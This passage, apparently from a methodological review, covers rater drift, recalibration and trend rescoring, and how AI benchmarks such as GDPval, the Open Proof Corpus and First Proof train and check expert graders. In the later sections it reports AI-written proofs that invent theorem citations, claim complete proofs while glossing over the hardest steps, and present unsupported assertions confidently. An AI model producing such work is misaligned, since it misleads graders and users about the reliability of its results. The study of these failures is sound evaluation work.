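Clinical examiners may drift within a single session. *DRIFT happens, sometimes* analysed average station scores from five administrations of the same 12-station examination. Candidates who went early appeared to gain an advantage, while those who went later appeared unaffected. Organisers of written examinations can limit this kind of unfairness by mixing work from all schools, so that no school's responses all reach graders at the start or end of a shift.

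Severity also changes from day to day. *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) reviews a study by Congdon and McQueen in which 16 graders scored the work of 8,285 primary school pupils over seven days. The researchers estimated each grader's severity for each day and found significant differences both between graders and between days for the same grader. With that much data, even small changes can be statistically significant, so the result does not show that many pupils would have received a different score on another day. Expertise may not prevent drift. In a 1991 study by Myford, also in Park's review, people who rated dramatic performances over a month changed significantly in severity whatever their level of expertise.

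Graders can drift without becoming more severe or more lenient. *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time* (Myford and Wolfe, 2009) analysed scores from the 2002 AP English Literature examination. Some graders became significantly more or less accurate as scoring went on, and others changed how they used the score categories. For example, a grader might gradually stop giving the highest and lowest scores. The best responses would then score too low and the weakest too high, but the grader's average difference from the agreed scores could stay near zero. Organisers would notice this only by checking the results separately for each score.

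Estimates of examiners' severity become unreliable over several months. Park describes a study by Harik and colleagues of a clinical skills examination, in which adjusting scores for severity worked when the estimates were one or two months old. After five or six months, the adjustments no longer helped and could make the scores worse. This is compatible with the fairly stable severity of PACES examiners, because an examiner can remain more severe than most colleagues while the number of points needed to correct their scores changes.

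The longest study, by Palermo, Bunch and Ridge, found that drift had little effect on students' results. It followed a multi-state American assessment through three yearly administrations, from 2016 to 2018, and measured graders' severity with seeded responses. Measurement Incorporated, the researchers' employer, summarises the findings in *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019). Mathematics scoring was relatively stable, and graders of short English answers became slightly more severe. Essay graders became slightly more severe on some qualities and moderately more lenient on others. Together, these shifts changed a student's final result by less than one point, on tests whose scales spanned 432 to 582 points.

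This is reassuring for tests of that kind, where each student's total drew on many questions and drift in opposite directions partly cancelled out. If a result depends on one essay or one report, any drift in how graders score it affects the result in full. One point also looks small in a range of several hundred, so the number of students who crossed a pass mark would be more informative.

Park's simulations suggest that a loss of discrimination, a grader's ability to tell responses of different quality apart, does more harm than a change in severity. When simulated graders became stricter or more lenient, the share of responses placed in the right category hardly changed, while changes in discrimination had a larger effect. But Park used a statistical model that estimates each grader's severity and adjusts for it. A change in severity would matter more in an examination that reports graders'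 scores without this adjustment.

### A recalibration session

NAEP's *Calibration of Scoring Raters* (2007) describes a short recalibration session for a team that scores on computers:

1. The supervisor looks through a pool of 300 responses to the question, together with the scores that graders have already given them.
2. From this pool, the supervisor picks responses that have the right score and will help keep the team on track, usually five to ten of them.
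3. Every grader on the team scores the same set.
4. When all have finished, the supervisor looks at a report on that set alone.

Teams generally did this after any break longer than 15 minutes, such as lunch, and at the start of a shift.

Because everyone scores the same responses, no grader looks inaccurate just because they were given harder ones. The supervisor can put the results in a table with a row for each response and a column for each grader, which makes it easy to distinguish a response that most of the team missed from a grader who missed several that everyone else scored correctly. Ten responses are too few to measure anyone's accuracy, as the arithmetic of short qualifying tests showed, but they are enough to start a useful discussion.

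One supervisor chooses the responses and decides which scores are right. If that supervisor has drifted along with the team, the recalibration session will confirm the new standard instead of restoring the old one. NAEP also allowed teams to use pre-scored sets. For questions repeated from earlier years, graders recalibrated on responses with scores from those years. Other organisers can get much of this protection by including two or three responses from the original range-finding in every set.

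### How long calibration lasts

Wendler and colleagues tested whether experienced GRE graders need to take a calibration test every day. Forty-six graders each scored up to 630 essays on one of two types of essay question. The effect of calibrating on the first day lasted through at least three days of scoring. The researchers concluded that daily calibration may be unnecessary and that calibrating less often is unlikely to reduce accuracy.

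The effect lasted at least three days, but these graders already knew the GRE standard well, and people learning a new rubric may lose it sooner. Accuracy may also have depended on the type of essay question. The mix of scores among the study's essays may not have matched live work, where graders may see fewer of the rare scores and have less practice with them.

Finn, Wendler and colleagues (2018), in *Does the Time Between Scoring Sessions Impact Scoring Accuracy?*, modelled the accuracy of GRE graders using the time since they last scored, the number of days they had scored in a row, and the time they spent on each essay. In live scoring, graders were less accurate after longer gaps. The researchers relate this to how people retain knowledge and skills. The two GRE studies are consistent if regular grading helps people remember the standard and they forget it during time away. Graders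 who take long breaks may also differ from those who do not, which could explain some of the effect.

### Whether feedback stops drift

Organisers can also tell graders how severe they have become and leave them to correct themselves. In *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, Hoskens and Wilson (2001) tried this with an essay question from the Golden State Examination, a Californian school test. They estimated each grader's severity in five successive periods and gave the results to table leaders, who interpreted them for the graders. The graders' severity moved towards the average over these periods.

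The feedback probably did not cause the movement towards the average. According to Park, a controlled comparison in the same study did not show that the feedback worked. Chance alone would have produced some movement in that direction, as with the outliers in the Align trial. In an earlier study, Wilson and Case reported graders' severity for every half-day. They found that graders still drifted significantly and that some responded to the feedback much more than others.

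Feedback was more clearly associated with change among job interviewers. Hartwell and Campion studied more than 20,000 structured interviews conducted by over 100 interviewers across more than four years. After interviewers learned how their ratings compared with the group's average, both severe and lenient interviewers moved closer to it. Chance may again explain part of this shift.

The lenient interviewers moved further than the severe ones, which points to a risk in using the average as the target. If lenient graders come down by 0.4 points and an equal number of severe graders go up by 0.2, the average for those graders falls by 0.1. The graders now agree better, but the feedback has made them more severe as a group, and repeated rounds could make them more severe still. Feedback should therefore compare graders with consensus scores, which stay fixed when the graders' own scoring shifts.

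### Trend rescoring

To find drift between years, organisers ask this year's graders to score some of last year's responses again. This is called trend rescoring, and it works when an examination reuses a question. The graders must not know which responses are old, or they may take more care with them.

McCaffrey and colleagues describe a hypothetical essay programme that checks for drift once a year. Staff draw work by 2,000 test takers from the previous three years, half of them American and half from other countries, with at least 25 responses at each score from 1 to 5. They mix these responses into the current work, then average the new scores for each group of responses that originally received the same score. If a group's average differs from its original score by more than 0.25 points, they flag the question for drift. Specialists then decide whether graders need more training or clearer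 materials.

With 25 responses, chance alone can trigger the flag. Suppose each new score has a 60% chance of matching the old one, a 20% chance of being one point higher and a 20% chance of being one point lower. Even with no drift, the average would move by more than 0.25 points about 4% of the time. With 100 responses, this would almost never happen. Organisers should therefore look for more than the minimum number of responses at any score that affects important decisions.

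At the top and bottom of the scale, a question can also be flagged when grading has not changed, and a larger sample will not fix this. A response that originally received a 5 can only get the same score or a lower one. Suppose that in the original year, a second grader gave a 4 to 30% of the responses that the first grader had scored 5, and a 5 to the rest, for an average of 4.7. If this year's graders score the same way, their average will also be 4.7 and the question will be flagged.

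If an examination never reuses questions, new graders have no old responses to score under the same rubric. In that case, McCaffrey and colleagues suggest comparing graders' scores with other results, such as scores on a multiple-choice section. If essay scores fall while multiple-choice scores stay level, the graders may have become more severe. But this year's test takers may also write less well than last year's, so this comparison is weaker evidence than rescoring old responses.

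### How the choice of old responses can mislead

Many programmes put all the old and new scores into one table and calculate the usual statistics. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) shows that both the exact agreement rate and the standard test for a change in the average can then be misleading. This happens because organisers choose how many old responses to include at each score, and the mix often differs from that in the original examination.

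McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova (2023), in *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring*, found the same fault in kappa and weighted kappa. In their example, a question is scored 0 or 1. On a second reading, graders again give a 1 to 90% of the responses that first received a 1, and a 0 to 60% of those that first received a 0. This year's graders behave exactly as the original graders did, so there is no drift. The table gives the results for three samples of old responses, with the first two statistics calculated from the researchers' figures.

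| Share of the sample that first received a 1 | Change in average score | Exact agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | +0.05 | 81% | 0.525 |
| 80%, as in the original year | 0 | 84% | 0.50 |
| 90% | −0.05 | 87% | 0.41 |

With the 70% sample, the graders appear to have become more lenient, and with the 90% sample, more severe. Exact agreement and kappa move in opposite directions. A response first scored 0 can only stay the same or go up, so a sample with extra 0s makes the new graders look lenient. The error can also hide real drift, and McClellan and colleagues note that an unlucky sample can leave almost no chance of detecting it.

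The simplest solution is to choose old responses in the same proportions as the original scores. But this may yield very few responses with a rare top score, and organisers need those to check whether graders still recognise it. According to *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025), NAEP compromises by mixing proportional and equal numbers from each score level.

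They recommend a comparison that works with any mixture. It requires a sample of responses that two people graded in the original year. For each original score, the organiser compares the new scores with the second scores from that year. In the earlier example, this year's average of 4.7 for responses that first received a 5 would match the original second graders' 4.7, so there would be no sign of drift. The organiser then combines the differences into one figure:

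**z = sum of (w × d) ÷ √(sum of (w² × s²))**

Here d is the difference between the two averages for one original score, s is the standard error of that difference, and w is the share of original responses that received that score. A z above about 2 or below about -2 suggests that the panel has drifted.

Donoghue and Sgammato tested this and several similar measures on simulated scores, with 1,000 runs for each of 78,750 combinations of conditions. When there was no drift, the usual test gave far too many false alarms if the sample had equal numbers at each score, and generally too many if it was mixed. The recommended measure gave a false alarm about 2% of the time with every kind of sample. It detected drift 79% of the time on average, but less often with small samples. Real graders may behave less regularly than simulated ones, but the fault in the usual test follows from arithmetic, so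 it does not depend on the simulation.

An organiser who expects to repeat an evaluation should have two people grade a random sample in the first year and keep both scores. Rescoring old responses early in the new grading period also helps. Donoghue and Sgammato note that a programme that discovers serious drift only at the end may have to treat the question as a different one in each year, or drop it from the second year's results.

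### When to recalibrate

The evidence is strongest for recalibrating after a gap. Graders who have been away for several days should score a new set of pre-scored answers before their scores count again. NAEP's 15-minute rule is much stricter and reasonable only when a set takes little time. For a grader who scores 200 short answers a day, two sets of ten each day would take up 10% of the work, while one set every three days would take up less than 2%.

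During continuous grading, experienced graders who know the rubric can reasonably start with a recalibration set every three scoring days. New graders, and any panel using a new rubric, should start with a set every day and space them out once their results are steady. A fixed schedule is worth keeping even when nothing seems wrong, because graders who have all drifted together will not notice.

Organisers should also recalibrate whenever scores on the seeded responses shift steadily in one direction, whether for one grader or for most of the panel. Recalibration corrects only later scores, so organisers need to use the dated scores on seeded responses to find out when the shift began, and have the work graded since then regraded.

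## How AI evaluations train and check their expert graders

Experts who grade AI output seldom go through the full sequence of training and checks that large examinations use. Most evaluations give them written instructions and have a second person grade at least some of the work. A few also use anchor responses, hidden checks or a practice round. Published accounts tend to be short, so some researchers may have taken steps they did not report.

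### Ranking AI work against a human's

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on professional tasks from 44 occupations, with deliverables such as slide decks and spreadsheets. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the relevant occupation ranked unlabelled deliverables and explained their choices in writing. The researchers counted how often a model's work beat or tied with a human professional's. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

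The experts who wrote the tasks had to pass a training course and a quiz. OpenAI, which ran the study, brought in additional experts to grade, and the paper does not make clear whether they took the same course and quiz. It also gives no pass mark and does not describe the questions, so the quiz may have tested knowledge of the project's rules rather than grading accuracy.

Ranking partly replaces anchors, because the human deliverable gives every grader the same point of comparison. A severe grader will think less of both deliverables, so severity largely cancels out. But graders can't learn from the human deliverable how to weigh one quality against another. Two graders could disagree about the same pair because one cares more about layout. Claude Opus 4.1, the best-performing model in the study, did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy, so weighing the two qualities differently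 could change which model leads. A few example comparisons with agreed results and reasons would show graders how far good formatting can make up for a wrong figure.

Graders agreed with one another 71% of the time, by a measure that gives partial credit. A win for the model counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and for two graders' scores H₁ and H₂:

**agreement = average of (1 − |H₁ − H₂|)**

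A win from one grader and a tie from the other count as half an agreement. Two graders who chose by tossing a coin would reach 50%, so 71% is only about two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues consider kappa and similar statistics less suitable for ordered scores like these, but weighted kappa can handle them and would have shown how far agreement exceeded chance.

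Agreement was higher for weaker models, which the researchers attribute to these models' work being easier to tell from a human's. Part of the increase, though, comes from graders agreeing by chance more often when one side usually wins. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work only 12.5% of the time. Ignoring ties, two graders who picked the model at random that often would agree on 78% of comparisons.

The grading was not fully blind either. The researchers removed model names from the files but did not change the style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. A grader who recognises AI work may let their opinion of AI affect the ranking. Organisers could find out how often graders can recognise AI work by asking them, after they submit each ranking, which deliverable they think a model produced.

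In a follow-up exercise that resembled back-reading, the researchers took tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the human and asked other experts how bad the model's work was. In about 23% of the ratings, the second expert thought the model's work was better. One of the possible answers was that the first grader had been wrong, so the second experts could tell what the first had decided. Without that knowledge, they might have reversed more results.

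### A pilot that improved the instructions

For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges with olympiad experience graded 5,062 proofs over four weeks. Six AI models had written the proofs for 1,010 competition problems. The judges marked each proof correct or incorrect and gave a short reason. They saw an official solution where one was available.

Before the main grading, four experienced judges graded about 300 proofs, with a second judge grading about 35% of them. The researchers encouraged the judges to ask about even small ambiguities, then revised the instructions and the grading software. The final instructions defined how many omissions and small mistakes a correct proof could contain, so that judges would not be too strict. This pilot served part of the purpose of range-finding, because it exposed vague rules while they were still easy to change.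 But the researchers do not describe keeping any pilot proofs as anchors or as a test for other judges.

A second judge graded about 10% of the proofs in the project. A coordinator reviewed the disagreements to see whether a judge had misunderstood something, the instructions were ambiguous, or someone had overlooked an error. Judges with many discrepancies discussed the instructions with the coordinator. Judges could also decline a proof outside their expertise or mark a verdict as uncertain, which they did for less than 3% of proofs.

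Most disagreements arose because a judge overlooked an error, which clearer instructions could not prevent. The judges had only two verdicts to choose from and a rule about omissions, so they had less need than Moore's professors to decide how serious an error was, but they still had to find it. Anchor responses may do little to help graders notice a false step in a long, confidently written argument. Practice on proofs with known errors seems more likely to help, though the project did not test this.

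After judges had graded several hundred proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues began giving them summaries by o4-mini, an OpenAI model, that pointed out possible gaps without giving a verdict. Judges said the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors. To check for bias, the researchers compared how often judges agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts before and after the change, and found no significant difference.

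That comparison might not reveal a blind spot that both judges share. If the summary lists two harmless gaps and misses a real error, both judges may spend their time on the gaps. They could guard against this by recording a verdict before they open the summary. O4-mini had also written 1,615 of the proofs, and it judged 81% of those correctly, compared with 83% to 87% of the proofs by three other models.

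### Why the error rate is probably above 5%

The judges agreed on 90.4% of the proofs that two of them graded. Dekoninck and colleagues use this figure to estimate p, the probability that a single judge gives the wrong verdict. With only two possible verdicts, two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong:

**0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²**

This rearranges to 2p² − 2p + 0.096 = 0, and the smaller solution is p = (1 − √0.808) ÷ 2, or about 5%. The larger solution, 95%, would mean that judges were nearly always wrong. The estimate comes from roughly 500 proofs, so sampling error alone gives it a range of about 4% to 7%.

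The equation also assumes that one judge's mistake does not make the other's more likely. A formula without this assumption is:

**average error rate = ½ × share of proofs with disagreement + share that both judges get wrong**

Every disagreement between two graders contains exactly one wrong verdict, so wrong verdicts from disagreements make up 4.8% of all verdicts. If mistakes are independent, both graders are wrong in only about 0.3% of cases. But that share could be higher, because an error subtle enough to fool one mathematician is more likely than average to fool another, and both may have read the same misleading summary. Double grading cannot measure how often both graders are wrong, because their verdicts agree.

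| Proofs that both judges get wrong | Agreement | True error rate per judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (independent mistakes) | 90.4% | 5.1% |
| 2% | 90.4% | 6.8% |
| 5% | 90.4% | 9.8% |
| 10% | 90.4% | 14.8% |

The average also doesn't show which proofs are affected. Judges marked 43% of the proofs correct. Suppose their only mistakes were overlooked errors, they made these mistakes independently, and the double-graded proofs were typical. Each judge would have accepted about 8% of the flawed proofs. Because most proofs were flawed, about one in eight of the proofs that a single judge marked correct would contain an error. That share would be higher if judges tended to overlook the same errors.

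To measure mistakes that graders share, organisers need proofs they already know to be correct or flawed. They could have several experts examine a few dozen proofs at length, then add the ones with confirmed errors to the graders' ordinary work as seeded responses.

### Two anchors for each quality

*EduIllustrate* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) prepared its graders more as examinations do. Twenty graduate students in science, engineering and education each scored the same 30 AI-generated explanations of school problems, which combined text with diagrams. They rated each explanation on seven qualities, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each.

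In a calibration session, the graders saw two anchors for each quality, a good explanation and a poor one, and discussed borderline cases. They then scored five practice explanations. This practice round was much like a qualifying test, except that graders who agreed too little with the rest of the group received more feedback before the real scoring began instead of being excluded.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, but works with any number of graders. Alpha was above 0.60 in the practice round. The table shows the results from the real scoring.

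| Quality scored | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 0.84 |
| Match between diagram and problem | 0.80 |
| Teaching effectiveness | 0.68 |
| Typographic clarity | 0.67 |
| Coordination of text and diagrams | 0.64 |
| Layout of diagrams | 0.32 |
| Visual consistency | 0.30 |

Agreement was lowest on layout and visual consistency, which the training had emphasised because they were the most subjective qualities. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may have helped a little or not at all. The choice of anchors may partly explain the low agreement. Graders saw a good example and a poor one, which illustrate scores of 1 and 0, but they also needed to see what earned 0.5.

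Alpha also tends to be low when the responses differ little in quality. This may partly explain the low alpha for visual consistency, where an AI judge gave all ten models in the study average scores between 82% and 92%. It is a poor explanation for layout, where the averages ranged from 48% to 85%. Bi and colleagues suggest that the definitions of visual consistency and layout need more work.

The practice round was unlikely to reveal the problem. It used only five explanations, and if the 0.60 was one figure for all seven qualities, it could easily have hidden weak agreement on two of them. The seven results in the table similarly average 0.61. An organiser should calculate agreement separately for each quality and fix any weak ones before the real scoring.

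### Rubrics and olympiad schemes for AI proofs

The experts in *QEDBENCH* graded proofs of 272 university-level problems, using a general rubric adapted to each problem. GPT-5.2 Pro drafted the adapted rubrics, Gemini 3.0 Pro checked them, and the experts revised them until the rubrics met their own standards. Two experts worked on each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. They also marked where each error occurred, so the third expert could go straight to the disputed step.

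Revising the rubrics let the experts object to them, but it may also have made some rubrics stricter than others, since each followed the views of the people assigned to that problem. The possible scores were 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1, and a proof needed at least 0.9 to pass, so the most useful anchors would be proofs just above and below the passing score. In describing how they selected and instructed the experts, the researchers don't mention anchors or a practice round.

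Other evaluations also use the olympiad's scale of 0 to 7. Human experts applied it in the 2025 study *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, and several projects in 2026 wrote olympiad-style instructions for AI graders. Writing instructions for a human panel involves the same choices.

Evaluators can write the grading scheme before seeing any proofs, as *PACE* (2026) does in testing AI on research-level conjectures. Each of its schemes is based on the question and the permitted background, lists complete solutions, partial progress and major errors, and applies unchanged to all three submissions. The IMO also writes its schemes first, because of its team leaders, and this order is a sensible precaution for researchers who compare their own system with others. They could still test the draft scheme on proofs by a model outside the comparison, which would reveal gaps like those Chen's team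 found in 2025.

Evaluation designers must also decide how much partial credit to give. The AI grader's instructions in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) reserve a 6 for almost correct proofs and a 1 for substantial progress named in the guidelines. Progress the guidelines don't name generally earns nothing. This rule is easy to apply consistently, but it can deny credit to an original approach that a problem captain would have recognised. *PACE* gives a substantial partial result a 3 or 4, scores that olympiad graders rarely use. These middle scores are reasonable for research, where partial results are often valuable, but they give graders more to disagree about and make anchors more important.

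A grading scheme must also stay the same from one proof to the next. Before grading each proof, the AI judge in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) divides 7 points afresh among the milestones of a complete solution, with at least 4 for the main idea and critical steps. The same step could therefore be worth 2 points in one proof and 3 in another. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), from the MathArena evaluation platform, instead has a model write a scheme from the official solution. The scheme must list separate points for alternative routes, and graders must not add points from different routes. A human panel could save time by using a draft like this, provided an expert approves it before grading starts.

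### Agreement thresholds, hidden checks and drift

Some projects require minimum agreement between graders. Under the protocol in *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), a study of reasoning under uncertainty, three annotators independently score 50 responses before the main work. If kappa for any pair is below 0.6, the researchers revise the rubric, usually by tightening its descriptions of the scores, and repeat the exercise. *EnterpriseVal* (2026), a proposal for evaluating AI in companies, allows a measure to influence a decision only if it meets the same threshold.

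With only 50 responses, luck affects whether a pair of annotators reaches the kappa threshold of 0.6. Suppose two verdicts are equally common and the pair would agree 75% of the time in the long run, for a kappa of 0.5. They would reach 0.6 on about a quarter of sets of 50. Each repetition needs new responses and gives them another chance to reach the threshold.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) deliberately left out calibration. Three Thai bar examiners each graded 50 answers to one question, and all three graded a shared set of 15. The researchers wanted to measure how much qualified examiners differ in interpreting the same answer, and they argue that calibration would have erased the differences. They point out that legal benchmarks often treat one expert's uncalibrated grades as the truth. That is a good reason to study uncalibrated graders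 and to calibrate them when the purpose is to score AI. A project can do both by having graders score one shared sample before training and another afterwards.

Hidden checks are less common. *Beyond Belief* (2026), a study of how easily language models accept misinformation, gave a third annotator 20 replies to grade. The first two annotators had already agreed on ten of them, and the third did not know which ten. These ten work like seeded responses, but replies that two people score alike are probably easier than average, and two people are more likely than a full panel to share a mistake.

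*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) shows how to remove a grader without biasing the result. A separate quality-control team could exclude graders for reasons such as failed attention checks or low agreement with others, but not for how their scores affected the measures under study. The team excluded one grader and kept 46. Restoring that person's 14 reviews would have changed the main result from 72.4% to 72.3%. Excluding a grader for low agreement is still risky unless someone has first read the grader's reasons.

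People who check an AI grader should score the work before they see the AI's scores. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026), three trained annotators wrote their own rubrics and graded business-case answers before they saw the automated rubrics or scores.

To check for drift, *Beyond the Document* (2026) uses a small version of trend rescoring. The researchers mixed sets of 60 answers from an earlier batch into later ones, and the same two AI judges scored them again without knowing which answers were repeats. The pass-fail verdicts matched 97% to 100% of the time. Both judges came from the same model family, and the result does not show how stable human experts would be. AI judges need such checks too. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, cites a case in which model updates changed an AI judge's severity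 by up to 133 points out of 1,000. With human experts, the repeated items should go to people who have not graded them before, because graders are likely to remember a report that took an hour to read.

So far, few AI evaluations seem to give graders a full qualifying test, with pre-scored responses, a pass mark and a rule for people who fail.

### What developers have to report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for what AI developers should publish about their tests for dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. A report can satisfy each of its 28 criteria fully, partly or not at all, and three of the criteria concern human graders.

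| Topic | What STREAM asks for |
|---|---|
| Who graded | Qualifications and affiliation; for full credit, also the number of graders and how the developer recruited them |
| Grader training | A note "where applicable" |
| Grading process | A description of the instructions or rubric, and whether grading was blind; for full credit, also the number of graders per item and how they settled disagreements |
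| Agreement | Whether it was high; for full credit, a suitable statistic |
| Qualifying test, accuracy on seeded responses, drift | No specific request |

STREAM's example of good reporting mentions a two-hour training session with the rubric and practice examples. But the request for this information applies only if graders were trained. A report that doesn't mention training could therefore mean that the graders had none or that the developer left it out. Stating that graders received no training would be more useful. McCaslin and colleagues also make clear that STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not of the evaluation itself, so a developer can earn full credit even if its graders were poorly prepared.

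In another of the standard's examples, three graders score each answer and disagree on 23% of the questions. They discuss these and drop the 7% on which they cannot reach consensus. Dropping questions can change a result, because a model that scores 60% on the remaining 93% could score from about 56% to 63% on the full set. Reports should give this range, along with an agreement figure calculated from the scores that graders gave before any discussion.

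Papers usually give the graders' credentials and one agreement figure but leave out details a reader would need to judge the training: what the practice material contained, how many graders failed any test, how often each grader matched scores that a panel had settled beforehand, and whether early and late grading followed the same standard. Patwardhan and colleagues mention a quiz but don't give its results, and Dekoninck and colleagues report agreement for all 13 judges together, which could hide one unreliable judge. Most of the missing information would fit in a short appendix, and a project that keeps dated scores for each grader already has much of the data.

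## Whether anchors from human work prepare graders for AI output

An organiser who wants to evaluate a new AI model has no pre-scored examples of its work, but may have plenty of pre-scored human essays, proofs or reports. Graders trained on the human work may learn to rely on signs of quality that are reliable in human work but not in AI output.

### How a useful shortcut can mislead

Graders can learn cues from anchors that the rubric doesn't mention. After studying a dozen human proofs, a grader may notice that the best ones are fluent, work out the details and cite the literature with confidence. These features often go with quality in human work, because people who don't understand an argument usually struggle to write it smoothly. The grader may then check only clumsy proofs closely.

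AI models can produce the same features in a proof that doesn't work. In *RMA*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe research-level AI proofs that read as finished and are convincing step by step but are incomplete as a whole. A key lemma may have no proof, or a citation may not support the claim.

Suppose graders take the shortcut of checking the hardest step of a polished proof only lightly, and miss half of the flaws there. If 10 out of 100 polished human proofs are flawed, the graders accept 5 of those and 90 sound ones, so they are right about 95 of the 100. If 50 out of 100 polished AI proofs are flawed, they accept 25 of those and 50 sound ones, so they are right about only 75, and a third of the proofs they accept are wrong. A qualifying test made up of human proofs would not reveal the problem, because these graders would do very well on it.

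The shortcut can also make graders too harsh. A correct AI proof that uses odd notation and doesn't separate the important steps from the routine ones may look like a confused student's work. If graders overrate some AI work and underrate the rest, their average score could still look right.

### The case that a rubric is enough

One counterargument is that a rubric defines quality regardless of who wrote the response. A false step is false in a human proof or an AI proof. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), which tests how well AI models write and check advanced proofs, instructs its annotators to inspect the entire argument, accept a claim only if the proof justifies it, and treat plausible but unsupported assertions conservatively. Annotators who follow these rules have no reason to rely on fluency.

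Experts also adapt. A grader who discovers one invented citation will probably look up the next.

But instructions cannot ensure that graders find an error, and most disagreements in the Open Proof Corpus arose because a judge missed one. Outside mathematics, rubrics often use phrases such as "well supported", and graders learn what these mean from the anchors. Graders also need time to adapt, and a specialist with only a few reports to grade may finish before noticing a pattern in the errors.

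### Thirty referees and 39 AI solutions

First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, gives AI systems problems that people have solved but not published. Its first batch, in February 2026, had no formal grading, and some of the AI solutions were nearly impossible to vet, according to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more careful procedure.

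Four AI systems attempted ten problems, and a technical failure left 39 solutions to grade. The organisers recruited three specialists for each problem, 30 in all, who met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June. Two or three of them graded each solution, depending on how intricate it seemed. Each solution was labelled with a random animal name to hide which system had written it. The specialists gave the most weight to correctness and also commented on novelty, exposition and citations. An editorial board then turned their recommendations into one verdict per solution.

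| Verdict | Meaning | Number of solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any disagreements are about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that takes significant work to repair | 3 |
| Reject | A strategy that may not be salvageable | 19 |

Abouzaid and colleagues don't mention any anchors or practice solutions, and some referees had to ask the editors where the boundaries between categories lay. The editors told them that a solution with a mathematical gap needed minor revisions if they would trust another specialist to repair it without seeing the repair, and major revisions otherwise. They also ruled that a correct, comprehensible solution could not be graded below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. These are good rules, but a practice round with a few borderline solutions might have shown the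 need for them before grading began.

The referees repeatedly found that AI solutions tended to work out routine steps in great detail and gloss over the hardest ones, which makes the shortcut dangerous. Some solutions claimed that a key step followed from "standard arguments", or cited papers that did not contain the result. All the referees of one solution to a problem about matroids, which are abstract structures in combinatorics, rejected it. The solution was mostly clear, but at the crucial step it offered only a vague paragraph and citations to important but irrelevant works.

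Another solution quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author. All three referees noticed that the paper contains no such theorem. In a third case, the AI system cited a real result but claimed it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", which in mathematics allows exceptions. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating this error, but all three referees recommended rejection.

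The referees also accepted correct work that was unpleasant to read. They judged two solutions to a lattice problem essentially flawless, although one was hard to check line by line and the other left out the ideas behind the argument.

These cases support the view that experts can see past style, at least in their own research area and with time to read closely. However, the cases include only errors that the referees caught. The organisers did not add any solutions with known flaws, so the number of errors the referees missed is unknown. The referees also knew they were grading AI work, since some of their reports refer to "the AI", and this may have made them more wary. They graded no human solutions alongside the AI ones, so the exercise cannot show whether they were stricter or more lenient with AI.

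### How often the referees agreed

Abouzaid and colleagues do not report an overall agreement rate, but the editors' summaries allow a rough estimate. They describe the recommendations as unanimous for 22 of the 39 solutions and divided for two. For the other 15, it is unclear whether every referee gave the same rating. The referees therefore agreed completely on between 56% and 95% of the solutions.

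Both known disagreements were between neighbouring categories. In one, a solution received one recommendation of "essentially flawless" and one of "minor revisions". In the other, referees debated whether to reject a solution or ask for major revisions, because it relied on a claim that was probably true but that nobody had proved. They spent a lot of time looking for a proof.

The true range may be closer to the top, since a serious split would probably have appeared in the summaries. But the referees worked in the same place and could ask one another to clarify mathematical points, so their recommendations were not fully independent. First Proof publishes the individual reports, which would allow a more exact calculation.

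### Separate scores in the third batch

A single verdict may not show why a solution lost credit. In June, one solution adapted parts of a published paper line by line without citing it. A human submission that did this would probably have been rejected immediately, but this one received minor revisions because its mathematics was correct. A solution with a small mathematical error could have received the same verdict.

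For First Proof's third batch, about 30 specialists met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October 2026 and gave separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution of earlier work, according to the announcement of the results (First Proof, 2026). The correctness scale ran from −1 to 1, and a score of 0.5 was enough to count as correct, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A wrong solution could score below zero, while a blank or openly partial answer got zero for correctness, according to *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026).

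This rule penalises AI systems for false confidence. In June, one system stated clearly that it had proved only part of a result, while another claimed a full proof based on the invented theorem. Both were rejected. Under the October rules, the first would have scored zero for correctness, and the second would probably have scored below zero.

The separate scores also show that correct solutions can be poorly written. ProofCouncil, a system built by an academic team, solved nine of the ten problems, but a third of its solutions had negative average scores for exposition. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and only four of its ten solutions had adequate citations. A grader who had learned from human anchors to distrust bad writing might have marked down some of this correct work. Separate scores let graders record poor exposition without lowering the score for correctness.

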